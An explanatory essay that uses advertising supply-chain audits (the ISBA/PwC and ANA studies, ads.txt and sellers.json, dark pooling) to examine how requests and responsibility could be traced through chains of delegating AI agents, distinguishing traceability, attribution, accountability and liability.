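# Tracing responsibility through chains of automated intermediaries: what online advertising audits suggest for AI agents

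## How automated chains work in advertising and among AI agents

Programmatic advertising is the automated buying and selling of online advertising space, often through an auction that runs while a page loads. Several firms stand between the advertiser and the website selling the space. Each handles one part of the job, takes a share of the money and keeps its own financial records. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calling software, sending messages or making payments, to carry out a task. Agents now pass parts of their tasks to other agents, some of which belong to other companies. In both settings, a request travels through a series of handovers, or hops, from one firm or agent to the next, and whoever made the request may see little beyond the first hop.

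Advertisers have had longer than users of AI agents to learn how automated chains work in practice. In the *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), commissioned by the British advertisers' trade body ISBA, the accountants PwC could match the buyer's record with the seller's for only 12% of 267 million ad showings. The reason for comparing this result with AI agents lies in how each chain works.

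### One impression, from the page request to the payment

Suppose a shoe company wants to reach runners, and a reader is about to open a newspaper's article on marathon training. The newspaper is the publisher, the shoe company is the advertiser, and each showing of an advertisement to a reader is an impression. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, described the firms between advertiser and publisher in *Appendix M*, a 2020 paper on the open market for display advertising.

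The shoe company and its media agency make most of their decisions before the reader arrives. The company gives the agency a budget, a target audience and perhaps a list of websites to avoid. The agency's staff plan the campaign and enter its settings in a demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids for advertising space on behalf of advertisers. In everyday terms the shoe company is the principal, the organisation on whose behalf everyone else acts. But agencies typically sign contracts with publishers and technology vendors as principals themselves, so the shoe company may have no contract with the firm whose software spends its money.

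When the reader then opens the article, the newspaper's page sends requests to several supply-side platforms (SSPs), software that offers publishers' advertising space for sale, and each SSP invites several DSPs to bid. Exchanges, the marketplaces that host these auctions, used to be separate businesses, but most have merged with SSPs, and people in the trade use the two words almost interchangeably. Because the newspaper offers the same space through several SSPs at once, a single DSP may receive several invitations for the same impression, and the CMA found no efficient way to remove the duplicates.

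The DSP compares the invitation with the settings of every active campaign and generates a bid for each one that fits. The size of the bid depends on how likely this reader is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy, on how fast the campaign is using up its budget, and on the type of auction. The sample request in IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB Version 3.0* (2020), an industry consortium's standard for these messages, gives bidders 150 milliseconds. People at the shoe company and the agency chose the rules that the software applies, but nobody at the company decides to buy this particular impression.

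Next the SSP discards bids that break the newspaper's own rules, for instance bids below its reserve price, and ranks the rest by priority and then by price. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and roughly the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Some SSPs also lower the winning bid on the buyer's behalf. The price of one impression can therefore legitimately differ between the DSP's log and the SSP's, which makes the two logs harder to match later.

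The publisher's ad server, the software that manages the newspaper's ad space, then compares the SSPs' winning bids with any deals the newspaper has made directly, and makes the final selection. If the shoe advertisement wins, the advertiser's ad server delivers the image and records where it appeared. A verification firm may also measure whether a person could have seen it.

An advertiser that wins an auction pays nothing until a billing event occurs, and each exchange sets its own rules for what counts as one. Index Exchange's help page *Billing notifications* defines it as the moment at least one pixel of the advertisement enters the visible part of the screen. A script then notifies the exchange and the DSP simultaneously, so each has its own record of the event. The two records may differ because SSPs and DSPs count delivered impressions by different methods, and some SSPs charge a fee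 that partly covers the discrepancies.

The money moves the other way, from the shoe company through the agency, the DSP and the SSP to the newspaper. SSPs can bear the risk that a DSP fails to pay, though the publisher DMG Media told the CMA that SSPs increasingly write contracts to avoid it. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) points out that the last payment goes to whoever holds the seller ID attached to the sale. A seller ID is an account identifier that the exchange issues, and its holder need not own the website where the advertisement ran.

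The fee ranges below come from *Appendix M*.

| Party | How it usually earns | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Media agency | 2–25% of the media spend, or a fixed fee | The plan, the budget, the invoices |
| DSP | About 5–20% of the media spend | Its bids, its wins, its charges to the campaign |
| SSP or exchange | 5–35% of the sale | Bids received, the sale price, the sum due to the publisher |
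| Publisher's ad server | A small fee per thousand impressions | The final choice and the advertisement that ran |
| Advertiser's ad server | A small fee per thousand impressions, or per click | Where each advertisement appeared |
| Verification firm | A separate charge to the buying side | Whether the advertisement was viewable |

Suppose the shoe company spends £10 per thousand impressions and each firm takes its percentage from what reaches it. With an agency fee of 5%, a DSP fee of 10% and an SSP fee of 20%, the sum shrinks to £9.50, then £8.55, then £6.84. The newspaper would receive about 88% of the money if every fee were at the bottom of its usual range, and 39% if every fee were at the top. An advertiser who knows only what it paid cannot tell how much of the money reached the newspaper.

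None of these firms holds the whole record, and the technical standard does not require any of them to. IAB Tech Lab wrote OpenRTB on the assumption that, in a given transaction, a firm has a business relationship only with its immediate neighbours and may or may not be aware of the larger chain. When one exchange sells through another, the exchange in the middle can therefore replace the DSP's billing notification address with its own, receive the notice, read the price, and then forward a notice to the original address. IAB Tech Lab expected intermediaries to do this almost always for billing. The DSP assumes that any notice it receives has the authority of the neighbour that sent it.

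Log-level data is more detailed evidence than totals because it has one entry per bid or impression. According to the CMA, some DSPs charge advertisers extra for it, and publishers may pay extra to get it from their ad servers. The parties at either end of the chain may therefore have to buy the records of their own transactions.

### One request through a chain of AI agents

Suppose a researcher asks an AI agent to get her to a conference in Lisbon for under £700 and home by Friday. The agent checks her calendar and searches for fares, using ordinary software as tools. It asks a travel company's agent to arrange the hotel, and that agent asks a hotel group's agent to find and hold a room. This is an agent chain, a sequence in which one AI agent passes all or part of a task to another. The researcher set the goal, her agent divided up the task, and the travel company's agent chose whom to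 ask. By the time the request reaches the hotel group's agent, her £700 limit for the whole trip may have become a £250 limit for the room, and the hotel group's log may contain the £250 but not the £700. The hotel and the travel company will charge for what they sell, as they would charge a human customer, and each operator will log its own part of the exchange, if it logs at all.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that such a handover assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. They add that delegation can be recursive, since an agent's whole assignment may be to find other agents and give them work. In that case, the user has not chosen the later agents in the chain and may not know they exist.

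Two protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools. A program that offers tools, such as a calendar or a database, publishes a list of them with the inputs each one needs. The AI model picks a tool from the list, and the application around the model sends the call and returns the result. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects an agent to other agents, including ones "that it did not author", in the words of the developer's guide *A2A Protocol v1.0*. An agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it without a human arranging the handover.

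Google launched A2A in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates the first stable version to 12 March 2026 and the protocol's move into the foundation, where MCP already was, to 17 August. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*. An early version of the A2A specification describes the protocol as a way for independent and "potentially opaque" agents to communicate and work together without access to each other's internal state. Companies want this because it lets them cooperate without handing over their prompts or data. It matters for tracing because the agent at one end of a handover sees what the other agent returned, but not necessarily how it got there.

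### Inside one company, and across several

In both advertising and AI agents, some chains run entirely within one company. Social media platforms sell their own advertising space through their own buying tools, so the entire sale can take place on one company's systems. Likewise, in many agent chains the same company runs both the orchestrator (the agent that plans the work) and the sub-agents. That company can set a common format for the logs, decide how long to keep them, and order its staff to produce them. Customers have only one company to complain to. Whether to keep records is that company's decision alone, though it can still neglect its logs or refuse to show them.

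When a task passes from one company to another, each company holds part of the evidence in its preferred format, and anyone who wants to combine the records needs permission from each. Tomašev and colleagues list the choices an agent may face: do the task itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, give it to an outside agent it has learned to trust, or give it to an agent it doesn't know. They expect the costs and the confidence to differ in each case. How easy it is to find out afterwards what happened will presumably differ too.

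An AI supply chain is a different sort of chain that is easy to confuse with this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations that supply one another with models, data, chips, capital and other inputs to AI. It warns that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations jointly produce a system. That applies even to a company that runs all its own agents, because it may well rent the model inside them. But supplying a model is not a hop in the sense used here, because the supplier provided part of the agent and did not receive the task from anyone.

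### Four things that can come apart

Tracing a decision does not by itself settle who must pay for it, though people often speak as if it did. Four different things need to be distinguished, and a small ordering mistake shows how they differ. An office manager asks an AI agent for twenty chairs, in boxes of ten if that is cheaper. The agent writes "20, boxes of ten" to a purchasing agent run by another firm. The purchasing agent orders twenty boxes, so two hundred chairs arrive instead of twenty.

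Traceability is the ability to use records to reconstruct every step between a request and its outcome. Here it is complete, because both firms kept every message. Attribution means identifying which party or component caused the outcome, and the messages are not enough to do that. One agent wrote an ambiguous line and the other misread it, and the mistake would not have happened if either had been more careful.

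Suppose tests then show that the purchasing agent misreads even unambiguous orders. That establishes attribution, but the firm behind the agent can still ignore the office manager, who has no contract with it. Accountability means that an identified party must explain an outcome and can face consequences for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts and extends the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, an oversight committee or a journalist. The actor owes the forum an explanation, and the forum may pass judgement. Without a forum, there is no accountability even if the party at fault has been identified.

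If the manager had a forum, such as the online marketplace that lists the purchasing agent, the marketplace might demand and receive an explanation from the agent's operator, then suspend the operator for a month. The operator would have been held accountable, but the office would still have 180 chairs it does not want. Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to bear or compensate a loss, and the operator would owe nothing if its terms validly exclude such losses.

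The four do not have to come in order. A law can make a party bear a loss even if nobody has shown that party to be at fault, and Cooper and colleagues observe that accountable actors may include people who did not directly cause the harm but have deep pockets or are in a position to explain it. A legislature that considered tracing unworkable could still decide who pays. Those harmed would then be compensated, but nobody would necessarily know what to fix.

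### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands". Writing about government, he noted that so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computers in 1996. When a mishap is the work of many hands, she wrote, its most obvious causes often lie somewhere other than where the decisions were made. She found the problem at four levels. Companies build software with no one person responsible for every decision; separate groups of engineers write separate modules; one program depends on others; and hardware can fail in ways that look like software faults. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later extended this to machine learning, where developers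 often build on models that are themselves the product of many hands. They think tracing harm through such layers is a hard technical problem that people can work on, rather than something unknowable in principle.

That seems right, but it covers only part of Thompson's worry. Part of the problem is not knowing who did what, and better records would reduce that. But ten committee members can approve a bad policy in public, with full minutes, and each can truthfully say it would have passed without her vote. The ambiguous chair order is a small example of the same problem, since it was still unclear whom to blame even though every message survived.

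Advertising firms record their sales because they bill from those records. Yet auditors struggled to match one firm's records with the next firm's, even with the cooperation of both buyers and sellers. What would it take to trace a request through a chain of AI agents run by several companies, and to establish who is responsible for the outcome and who must pay?

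## What the advertising audits could and could not trace

In January 2018 a steering group of ISBA's members asked what their programmatic supply chains looked like and how to judge what they were getting for their money. According to PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?*, nobody had mapped the process between advertiser and publisher from start to finish. Advertisers' associations had already investigated the cost of the intermediaries twice, but O'Brien, ISBA's head of media, writes in *UK programmatic audit suggests improvements in online advertising transparency* that the industry had made little or no improvement since. ISBA added the publishers' data so that an auditor could follow the money from both ends.

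### The 2020 study

Fifteen advertisers, including Tesco, Unilever and British Airways, paid for the audit. Together they spent more than £800 million a year on media in Britain, about a tenth of it programmatically. Twelve publishers, including the Guardian, News UK and the Telegraph, took part at no cost and shared their revenue data. The intermediaries between the two groups were eight media agencies (the study's summary gives twelve, but its list of participants has eight), five DSPs and six SSPs. PwC collected records of advertisements shown between 1 January and 20 March 2020 and processed 2.2 billion lines of data.

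The study covered prominent, reputable firms, and PwC presumed in its introduction for ISBA that the results would be no better for less prominent ones. The study also covered only a small part of what the advertisers bought. Their advertisements appeared on an average of 40,524 websites, and the twelve publishers in the study received only 19% of the impressions.

PwC matched 31 million of the 267 million impressions that the fifteen advertisers had bought from those twelve publishers, a match rate of 12%. The matched impressions had travelled along 290 supply chains, out of more than 1,000 that PwC detected, according to Digital Content Next's *New ISBA research challenges the programmatic supply chain* (2020). Fifteen advertisers and twelve publishers can make only 180 pairs, so some pairs must have been trading through several supply chains.

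For every £100 that advertisers spent on matched impressions, the average split was as follows.

| Where the money went | Amount | How PwC arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| Media agency | £7 | Converted fixed fees and commissions into a percentage |
| DSP | £8 | Fees in the data, which on average agreed with the contracts |
| Buyer-side technology | £10 | Mainly ad serving, verification and data |
| Unknown delta | £15 | The difference between the DSPs' records and the SSPs' |
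| SSP | £8 | Fees in the data, somewhat higher than the contracts implied |
| Seller-side technology | £1 | A 5% charge on some sales, of which some participants seemed unaware |
| Publisher | £51 | Revenue after all fees |

The £51 is an average over supply chains, and PwC weighted each chain equally, regardless of how much money passed through it. Publishers therefore received about half the money in the average chain, but not necessarily half of all the money spent. The twelve publishers' individual shares ranged from 49% to 67%, with a simple average of 58%. PwC could identify the format and type of sale for only about 60% of the matched impressions, and publishers generally received a smaller share on the rest.

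### What the unknown delta measures

The missing £15 drew most of the attention. For each matched impression there are two prices on file. The DSP has recorded its winning bid, and the SSP has recorded its gross revenue, which is what it took for the impression before deducting its own fee. The unknown delta compares them:

unknown delta = (DSP's winning bid − SSP's gross revenue) ÷ advertiser's total spending

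In the table, £75 is left after the agency, the DSP and the buyer-side technology firms have taken their fees. The SSPs' records account for £60, made up of £8 for the SSPs themselves, £1 for technology and £51 for publishers. The £15 gap therefore arises entirely between the DSP and the SSP, and is a fifth of the money that should have passed between them.

This figure excludes disclosed fees, which have their own lines in the table, and it does not measure fraud, though people have taken it for both. When a shoe company pays to show an advertisement to a bot posing as a reader, the DSP logs a bid and the SSP logs a sale, and the delta is zero if the two prices agree. The same is true of an advertisement at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolls down to see. ISBA noted that the study did not address spending lost to fraud, because it dealt mainly with matched impressions.

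The delta does not support the more serious charge of theft either, because a difference between two records does not establish that anyone received the money. Yet Cross-Kovoor (2023), in *Programmatic Advertising's "Unknown Delta" Drops to Three Percent in Second ISBA/PwC Study*, described the money as having "ended up in unknown hands", and much of the trade talked about it the same way.

PwC could not say with certainty what the delta represented, but it listed possible causes. Some of the gap may come from estimates PwC made where data was missing, or from currency conversions. Some may come from bid shading, the lowering of a winning bid after the auction. If the DSP's log still contains the higher bid, there is a delta even though nobody has lost money. Other causes would mean that a firm kept the money: DSP or SSP fees that the data did not reveal, financing arrangements and trading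 deals made after the auction, or technology firms reselling the space to one another, each taking a cut. PwC also left room for causes it had not thought of.

The delta ranged from 0% to 86% across supply chains, and was between 2% and 23% in most of them. A single hidden charge across the whole market would be unlikely to produce such a wide range. Sam Tomlinson, the partner who led the study, called the system "messy, not Machiavellian" in his later account for PwC. He guessed that many causes contributed a few percent each, and was more certain that classic ad fraud was not the cause.

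PwC also found that chains with higher recorded fees tended to have smaller deltas. Some such correlation would appear whatever the delta consisted of, because the fees and the delta are shares of the same £100 and a larger fee leaves less for everything else. The correlation therefore doesn't show that hidden fees made up the difference where recorded fees were low, and PwC drew no conclusion about causes from it.

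The most important limit on the 15% is that PwC measured it only on the 31 million matched impressions. Calculating the delta requires a pair of records, so it was not measured for the other 88%, about 236 million impressions. Digital Content Next described the delta as winning bids that could not be matched to any SSP revenue, but that combines two separate failures. Sometimes the auditor cannot find the seller's record at all, and sometimes the auditor has both records but the sums disagree.

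The results for the matched impressions also could not be generalized to the rest. Birmingham (2023) reports in *'Unknown delta'* that PwC stressed that in 2020 it had no good reason to expect similar results from the unmatched impressions. If every impression had cost the same, the delta found in the matched impressions would account for less than two percentage points of total spending (15% of 12%), and the delta across all impressions could have been almost any share above that.

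### Why most of the impressions stayed unmatched

The advertisers and publishers were eager to share their own data, but after they signed up, PwC still took nine months to gather it from the technology firms. Tomlinson thought it should have taken a few days.

Getting permission to release data caused much of the delay. The record of a sale describes the dealings of at least two firms, and it was unclear who had to agree to its release. PwC had to ask up to four parties to approve one data set for one part of one supply chain. Some SSPs would not release a publisher's sales data until the DSPs had given permission. Tomlinson described the combined result as "systemic irrationality", though each firm had a sensible reason for its caution, since it might otherwise have breached a contract with a customer.

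Outdated and unclear contracts made tracing harder. Some agreements between publishers and SSPs predated the auction methods in use, and some left unclear whether "revenue" meant the amount before or after fees. Many publishers had a contractual right to audit their SSPs, but PwC found that they rarely used it. Better contracts alone would not have produced an audit trail unless publishers also used their audit rights.

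When the data did arrive, the firms' records were often incompatible. One firm had recorded the time of an impression as 1581900137000, which is 17 February 2020 expressed in milliseconds since 1970. Another had recorded only the date, 11.01.20, so two showings of the same advertisement on the same page that day could not be told apart. The column for money might be headed "net_revenue", "trackerRevenue" or "EstimatedBackfillRevenue". Some sums were in pounds and pence, others in dollars to nineteen decimal places. At £10 per thousand impressions, each impression costs a penny, so a log rounded to the nearest penny would show the same price for an impression bought at £6 per thousand as for one bought at £14.

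Worse still, some firms had kept only totals. Suppose a DSP's log shows that the shoe company spent £3,140 on the newspaper's website in February, while the SSP's records show only that it sold that DSP £40,000 of the newspaper's space for all the DSP's customers combined. Both totals may be accurate, but an auditor could not check one against the other. Log-level data would let the auditor pick out the shoe company's purchases and check them one by one.

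According to O'Brien, the unmatched 88% could not be traced because data was aggregated, missing, unavailable, caught up in contractual problems or "simply refused". Poor record-keeping and deliberate refusal both lowered the match rate, so a low rate cannot show which firms were hiding something. It does show that the firms had not set up their records to let anyone trace a payment from one company to the next.

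### The permission letter and the list of fields

After the study, ISBA brought together the trade bodies for publishers, agencies and technology firms in a taskforce. Representatives of more than 45 organisations held calls every three weeks for 18 months. In February 2022 they published a toolkit whose two main parts were a standard letter asking for data and a list of the data to ask for.

The current version of the letter, AOP's *Audit Permission Letter* (2024), replaces separate negotiations over confidentiality with a form the whole industry can recognise. (AOP is the Association of Online Publishers, which took part in both British studies.) An advertiser or publisher enters the independent auditor's name, the period under review and the data required, then sends the form to a technology firm, which signs if it agrees. The auditor may use the data only to examine costs and fees in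 the requesting company's own supply chain, and must delete it afterwards unless a law or regulator requires otherwise. An auditor that loses or misuses the data is liable to the firm that supplied it.

These terms address the concerns that delayed the 2020 study, but they have weaknesses. The letter does not oblige a firm to sign, and a firm that does sign promises only reasonable efforts to supply complete and accurate data, "to the extent available", and is not liable for errors. The audit covers only transactions under a contract to which the requesting company or its agency is a party. On a literal reading, an advertiser that has a contract with a DSP but none with the SSPs will need a publisher at the other end of the chain to send its own letter. The letter also forbids adding the data to pools or benchmarks, so audits of individual companies cannot easily be combined to study the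 whole market.

The Data Fields List, attached to the letter, has 21 suggested required fields and some optional ones. The reasons given for each field show how the matching works. To trace the shoe advertisement, an auditor looks in the DSP's and SSP's logs for entries with the same advertiser, publisher, web page, device type and time, allowing for a short lag. If exactly one entry in each log fits, the auditor treats them as the same impression. The auditor can then use the remaining fields to compare what the advertiser paid for the space, the fees the DSP added, the SSP's gross revenue and fee, and what was left for the publisher. Where the two firms use different currencies, the list includes the exchange rate at the time of the impression, which should remove one of PwC's suspected causes of the delta.

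The list contains no identifier that both firms would have recorded for an individual impression. An auditor has to infer from the circumstances which entries belong together, and may be unable to match them if the newspaper shows two of the shoe company's advertisements on the same page at the same time. An Australian publisher told Birmingham that open marketplaces would remain opaque without a unique transaction ID that an auditor could trace from end to end. The Australian competition regulator had proposed such an ID, while the industry body IAB Australia raised privacy concerns.

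Deal identifiers help auditors match DSP and SSP records. In a private marketplace, a publisher offers its space to selected buyers on agreed terms, and each agreement has a deal ID. If the DSP and the SSP both record it, an auditor can narrow the search to sales under that agreement before comparing times and pages. All impressions in a deal share the same ID, so it cannot identify a particular impression, but it does confirm that the sale was private. The optional fields also include the seller's ID from sellers.json, a file in which an exchange lists the sellers it deals with.

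### The 2022 repeat

PwC repeated the study in September and October 2022 with 11 advertisers, seven agencies, six DSPs, six SSPs and ten publishers. The whole exercise took nine months, compared with 18 for the first by ISBA's count. All the technology firms in the study supplied log-level data.

PwC analysed 1.3 billion impressions and matched 61 million from end to end. The official match rate was 58%, which implies that PwC could in principle have matched about 105 million. Because PwC had changed its method, it recalculated the 2020 results, which raised the unknown delta for that year from 15% to 17% and the publishers' share from 51% to 57%. Compared like for like, the delta fell from 17% to 3% and the publishers' share rose from 57% to 65%. According to The Media Leader, the delta was 3% in open marketplaces and under 1% in private ones.

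| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions eligible for matching | 267 million | about 105 million |
| Matched from end to end | 31 million | 61 million |
| Match rate | 12% | 58% |
| Unknown delta, by the newer method | 17% | 3% |
| Publishers' share, by the newer method | 57% | 65% |

The match rate rose nearly fivefold, from 12% to 58%, because PwC matched about twice as many impressions as before, out of a pool less than half the size. The pool shrank for legitimate reasons, since there were fewer participants and the campaigns were different. But a reader who sees only the two rates will probably overestimate the increase in the number of traced impressions.

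Augustine Fou, a researcher on ad fraud, divided the 61 million by all 1.3 billion impressions and concluded that advertisers could trace only 4% of what they had bought (the division gives closer to 5%). Most of the 1.3 billion presumably ran on websites whose publishers had not joined the study, as in 2020, so PwC had no sellers' records to match. Fou's figure greatly understates how well matching works when both sides cooperate, but it is more useful to an advertiser who wants to know how much of its spending anybody has traced.

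The 3% also comes with a condition that the 15% did not. The delta for all 105 million or so impressions would be about 3% if the unmatched ones resembled the matched ones, which PwC now believed there was good reason to expect. If the unmatched 42% instead had the old delta of 17%, and all impressions cost the same, the overall delta would be about 9%, still a clear improvement on 2020.

### How much credit the toolkit deserves

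O'Brien attributes the changes entirely to the taskforce, and the timing supports her. The toolkit came out seven months before the data collection, firms supplied the log-level data it calls for, and the study took half as long. A standard letter could plausibly have saved months of negotiation.

The fall in the delta is harder to credit to the letter and the list, because much else had changed. Diageo and Domino's had joined, and the study had fewer advertisers, agencies and publishers than in 2020. ISBA had heard that some technology firms were already making log files easier to get and waiving their demands for permission. Ari Paparo, who hosts a podcast on advertising technology, thought it "very questionable" to attribute the improvement to the business rather than to the study's methods. PwC also had no comparison group of similar firms audited without the toolkit.

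Another proposed explanation, that more buying had moved to private marketplaces, can account for at most a small part of the fall. The investor Eric Franchi said on the same podcast that this move alone could account for a ten-point change. Private marketplaces did have a smaller delta, but the delta in open marketplaces was only 3% in 2022, so even an advertiser that bought nothing privately would have seen a figure far below 17%.

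PwC's own labour seems to have mattered more. Its data scientists had to press the technology firms repeatedly for usable data, and one firm got it right only on the fifth attempt, with a lot of help. O'Brien writes that without correct data, the delta would still have been in double figures. An ISBA spokesperson told Birmingham that the result was possible only with "excessive support" from PwC and that the rest of the market would not be expected to match it.

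This admission is also the best available clue to what made up the original delta. If bad data could have kept the delta above 10% in 2022, it may well have produced much of the 15% in 2020, and some of the money counted as missing was probably just badly recorded. But a firm that is slow to hand over its records might also have an undisclosed margin to protect, and neither study can distinguish bad data from hidden margins.

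The toolkit probably did the most to speed up access, while the records matched better mainly because the participants were willing and PwC was persistent. An ordinary advertiser can download the letter for free but cannot count on having a team of data scientists to chase the replies. When the taskforce issued its revised toolkit in 2024, VideoWeek (2024) wrote that the difficulties could still easily put off a single advertiser trying to fit an audit around its regular ad buying.

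### The American audits

In the United States, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) had trouble getting access to data before it could match any of it. Sixty-seven companies wanted to join its *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), 44 completed the legal work, and 21 took part. The rest could not overcome legal and other obstacles to getting their log-level data. Only 52% of the 21 participants had a direct contractual right to data from their demand-side platform (DSP), according to the law firm Reed Smith.

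The sample of technology firms was also selective. The researchers approached 19 and received logs from 12. The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, which all ran leading DSPs, did not participate. Google did not actively participate with its DSP either, but the researchers obtained that DSP's logs directly from advertisers or their agencies. This works only if the customer already has access to the data. The advertisers used 54 SSPs between them, and the researchers requested logs only from those that handled more than 5% of at least one advertiser's spending.

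The final sample still covered 35.5 billion impressions and $123 million of spending between September 2022 and January 2023. Once firms had supplied their logs, more than 99% of the records matched. The ANA's test was easier to pass than the ones behind ISBA's much lower figures of 12% and 58%. The ANA left out impressions for which a firm had refused to hand over data, whereas PwC's 2020 match rate counted them as failures. The ANA also counted an impression as verified if any two of the DSP, the SSP and the verification firm had a record of it, so a match did not have to reach the seller.

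Even so, the ANA's result suggests that computers can match the records almost perfectly when the logs exist and their owners release them. The obstacles were mostly contracts and firms' reluctance to share. The investigations firm Kroll, which conducted 35 interviews for the study, also found that many buyers did not know what log files were or what to do with them.

The study's best-known result was that only 36 cents of each dollar entering a DSP effectively reached the consumer. This figure has a different end point from the 51% that reached publishers in Britain, though readers often compare the two. The ANA first deducted 29 cents for transaction costs, mainly the fees of DSPs and SSPs. It then deducted 35 cents for impressions it considered poor: those that nobody could have seen, that no verification firm could measure, that bots generated, or that appeared on "made for advertising"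 websites, which exist mainly to carry advertisements.

Auditors can sometimes trace all the money spent on a poor impression. Suppose the shoe company pays a penny for an advertisement at the bottom of a page, and the auditors trace every fraction of it through the DSP and the SSP to the publisher. If no reader scrolls down, the publisher's share still counts towards PwC's 51%, but the ANA counts the whole penny as spent without reaching anyone. Conversely, if a reader sees an advertisement on an excellent website, the ANA will count it as good even if an SSP has concealed part of its margin.

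Since 2024 the ANA has published this measure regularly under the name TrueAdSpend. It rose from 36.0% in 2023 to 43.9% in 2024, fell to 36.3% in the last quarter of 2025, and recovered to 43.3% in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). The latest figure is 45.1%, for the second quarter of 2026, in Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). (Fiducia is the company whose software matches the logs.)

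The reasons for these movements confirm that the index measures quality. Spending on advertisements that nobody could have seen fell from 22.7% at the end of 2025 to 13.3% in the next quarter and 10.1% in the quarter after that. Transaction costs rose over the same period, from 23.7% to 27.2%. The index went up because advertisers bought better space, although they paid more in fees. It does not measure the share of their money that an auditor could follow, which might have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

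The index could hardly detect a change in traceability. The ANA builds it from the logs of DSPs and verification firms, and does not compare what DSPs paid with what SSPs received, the comparison that produced the unknown delta in Britain. In its published breakdown for early 2026, the fees and the sellers' revenue add up to exactly 100% of spending, with no line for unexplained money.

Comparisons between quarters also need care. The ANA's list of reports puts the share of spending on effective media in the third quarter of 2025 at 47.1%, but ANA (2025), the press release for that quarter, puts TrueAdSpend at 39%. Since Fiducia calls the later 45.1% a record, the 47.1% must come from a different calculation. The group of advertisers contributing data also changed, growing from 35 to 66 at the start of 2026.

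That growth is a better measure of traceability than the headline index. In the third quarter of 2025, 39 advertisers had asked their suppliers for log-level data, and 21 of them (54%) had obtained access and were contributing the data to the ANA's benchmark. By the first quarter of 2026, 66 of 86 (77%) were contributing. These advertisers chose to join a transparency programme, however, and a DSP's log covers only the buying end of the supply chain. The ANA's register of which firms supply log-level data still lists Meta, TikTok and X as "unknown".

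## Published lists of authorised sellers, and how they fail

The PwC and ANA audits took months and began after the advertisers had spent their money. A DSP can check a seller before bidding by using lists that publishers and exchanges post on their websites. IAB Tech Lab introduced the first of these lists in 2017 to combat domain spoofing, in which the owner of a worthless website offers its space under the address of a respected one. Anyone can read the lists for free and without a permission letter, but they contain only what the firms that wrote them chose to declare.

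### One check from three standards

A publisher posts a file called ads.txt on its website, listing each account authorised to sell its ad space. Each line gives the exchange's address, the account's seller ID, and the word DIRECT if the publisher sells through its own account or RESELLER if another firm resells the space.

An exchange or SSP posts a file called sellers.json, with one entry for each account it may have to pay. The entry gives the seller ID, the account holder's name and web address, and a type: PUBLISHER, INTERMEDIARY or BOTH. The standard lets an exchange mark the name and address as confidential.

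The SupplyChain object connects the two files to a particular sale. It is a list inside the bid request. Each seller that handles the request is supposed to add an entry with an exchange's address and the seller ID of the account used there. Without this list, a buyer can see the firm that sent the request but not the firms before it.

Suppose the newspaper offers its space to an SSP, the SSP resells it through an exchange, and the exchange sends a bid request to the shoe company's DSP. The request's SupplyChain object has two entries, "ssp.example, account 4471" and "exchange.example, account 902", and the DSP looks up both.

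| File | Entry the DSP needs to find | What the entry supports |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange's sellers.json | Account 902 belongs to ssp.example, an INTERMEDIARY | The exchange got the space from the SSP |
| The SSP's sellers.json | Account 4471 belongs to newspaper.example, a PUBLISHER | The SSP got the space from the newspaper |
| The newspaper's ads.txt | ssp.example, 4471, DIRECT; and exchange.example, 902, RESELLER | The newspaper allows both accounts to sell its space |

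If all the entries agree, the DSP can bid. If a fraudster opens account 5510 at the same SSP and sends a request under the newspaper's address, the DSP can decline because the newspaper's ads.txt has no line for that account. Buyers had no such check before 2017, and fraudulent sales of this kind were widespread.

The DSP has compared the firms' statements and learned only that they agree, so the chain is declared but not verified. Verifying it would require evidence from outside those statements that the advertisement passed through these firms and appeared on this page. Agreement is still useful, because one dishonest firm can't edit the other firms' files. It is much less useful when two firms profit from the same false impression, or when nobody has checked what an account holder does with its account. The same gap between declared and verified chains could arise among AI agents, for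 which the advertising industry has started to write similar lists, such as adagents.json.

### How a bad site passes the check

Publishers often share a seller ID for ordinary reasons. For example, a company with several websites may run them all through one account, which is called pooling. When the websites are unrelated, the trade calls it "dark pooling", because buyers can no longer tell whose ad space they are getting.

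Vekaria and colleagues illustrate this with an invented sports publisher that owns sportsnews.example and a basketball site, nbanews.example. An exchange vets the company and issues it a seller ID, which both sites list in their ads.txt files. The publisher then lets an unrelated site, fakesportsnews.example, use the same ID for a share of the revenue. The exchange would have rejected this site if it had applied for its own account.

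The fake site copies the line into its own ads.txt. When a reader opens one of its pages, the bid request carries the fake site's true address and the shared seller ID. The DSP's basic checks succeed because the site has authorised the account and the exchange has registered it. The shoe company's advertisement then runs beside an invented match report, and the exchange pays the sports publisher, which passes on a share.

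The exchange's file gives sportsnews.example as the account holder, but the request came from fakesportsnews.example. A strict DSP could refuse to bid because of this mismatch, but it would then have to refuse the basketball site too, since its address doesn't match either. To tell the two apart, the DSP would need to know which websites belong to which company, and no complete public list of this exists.

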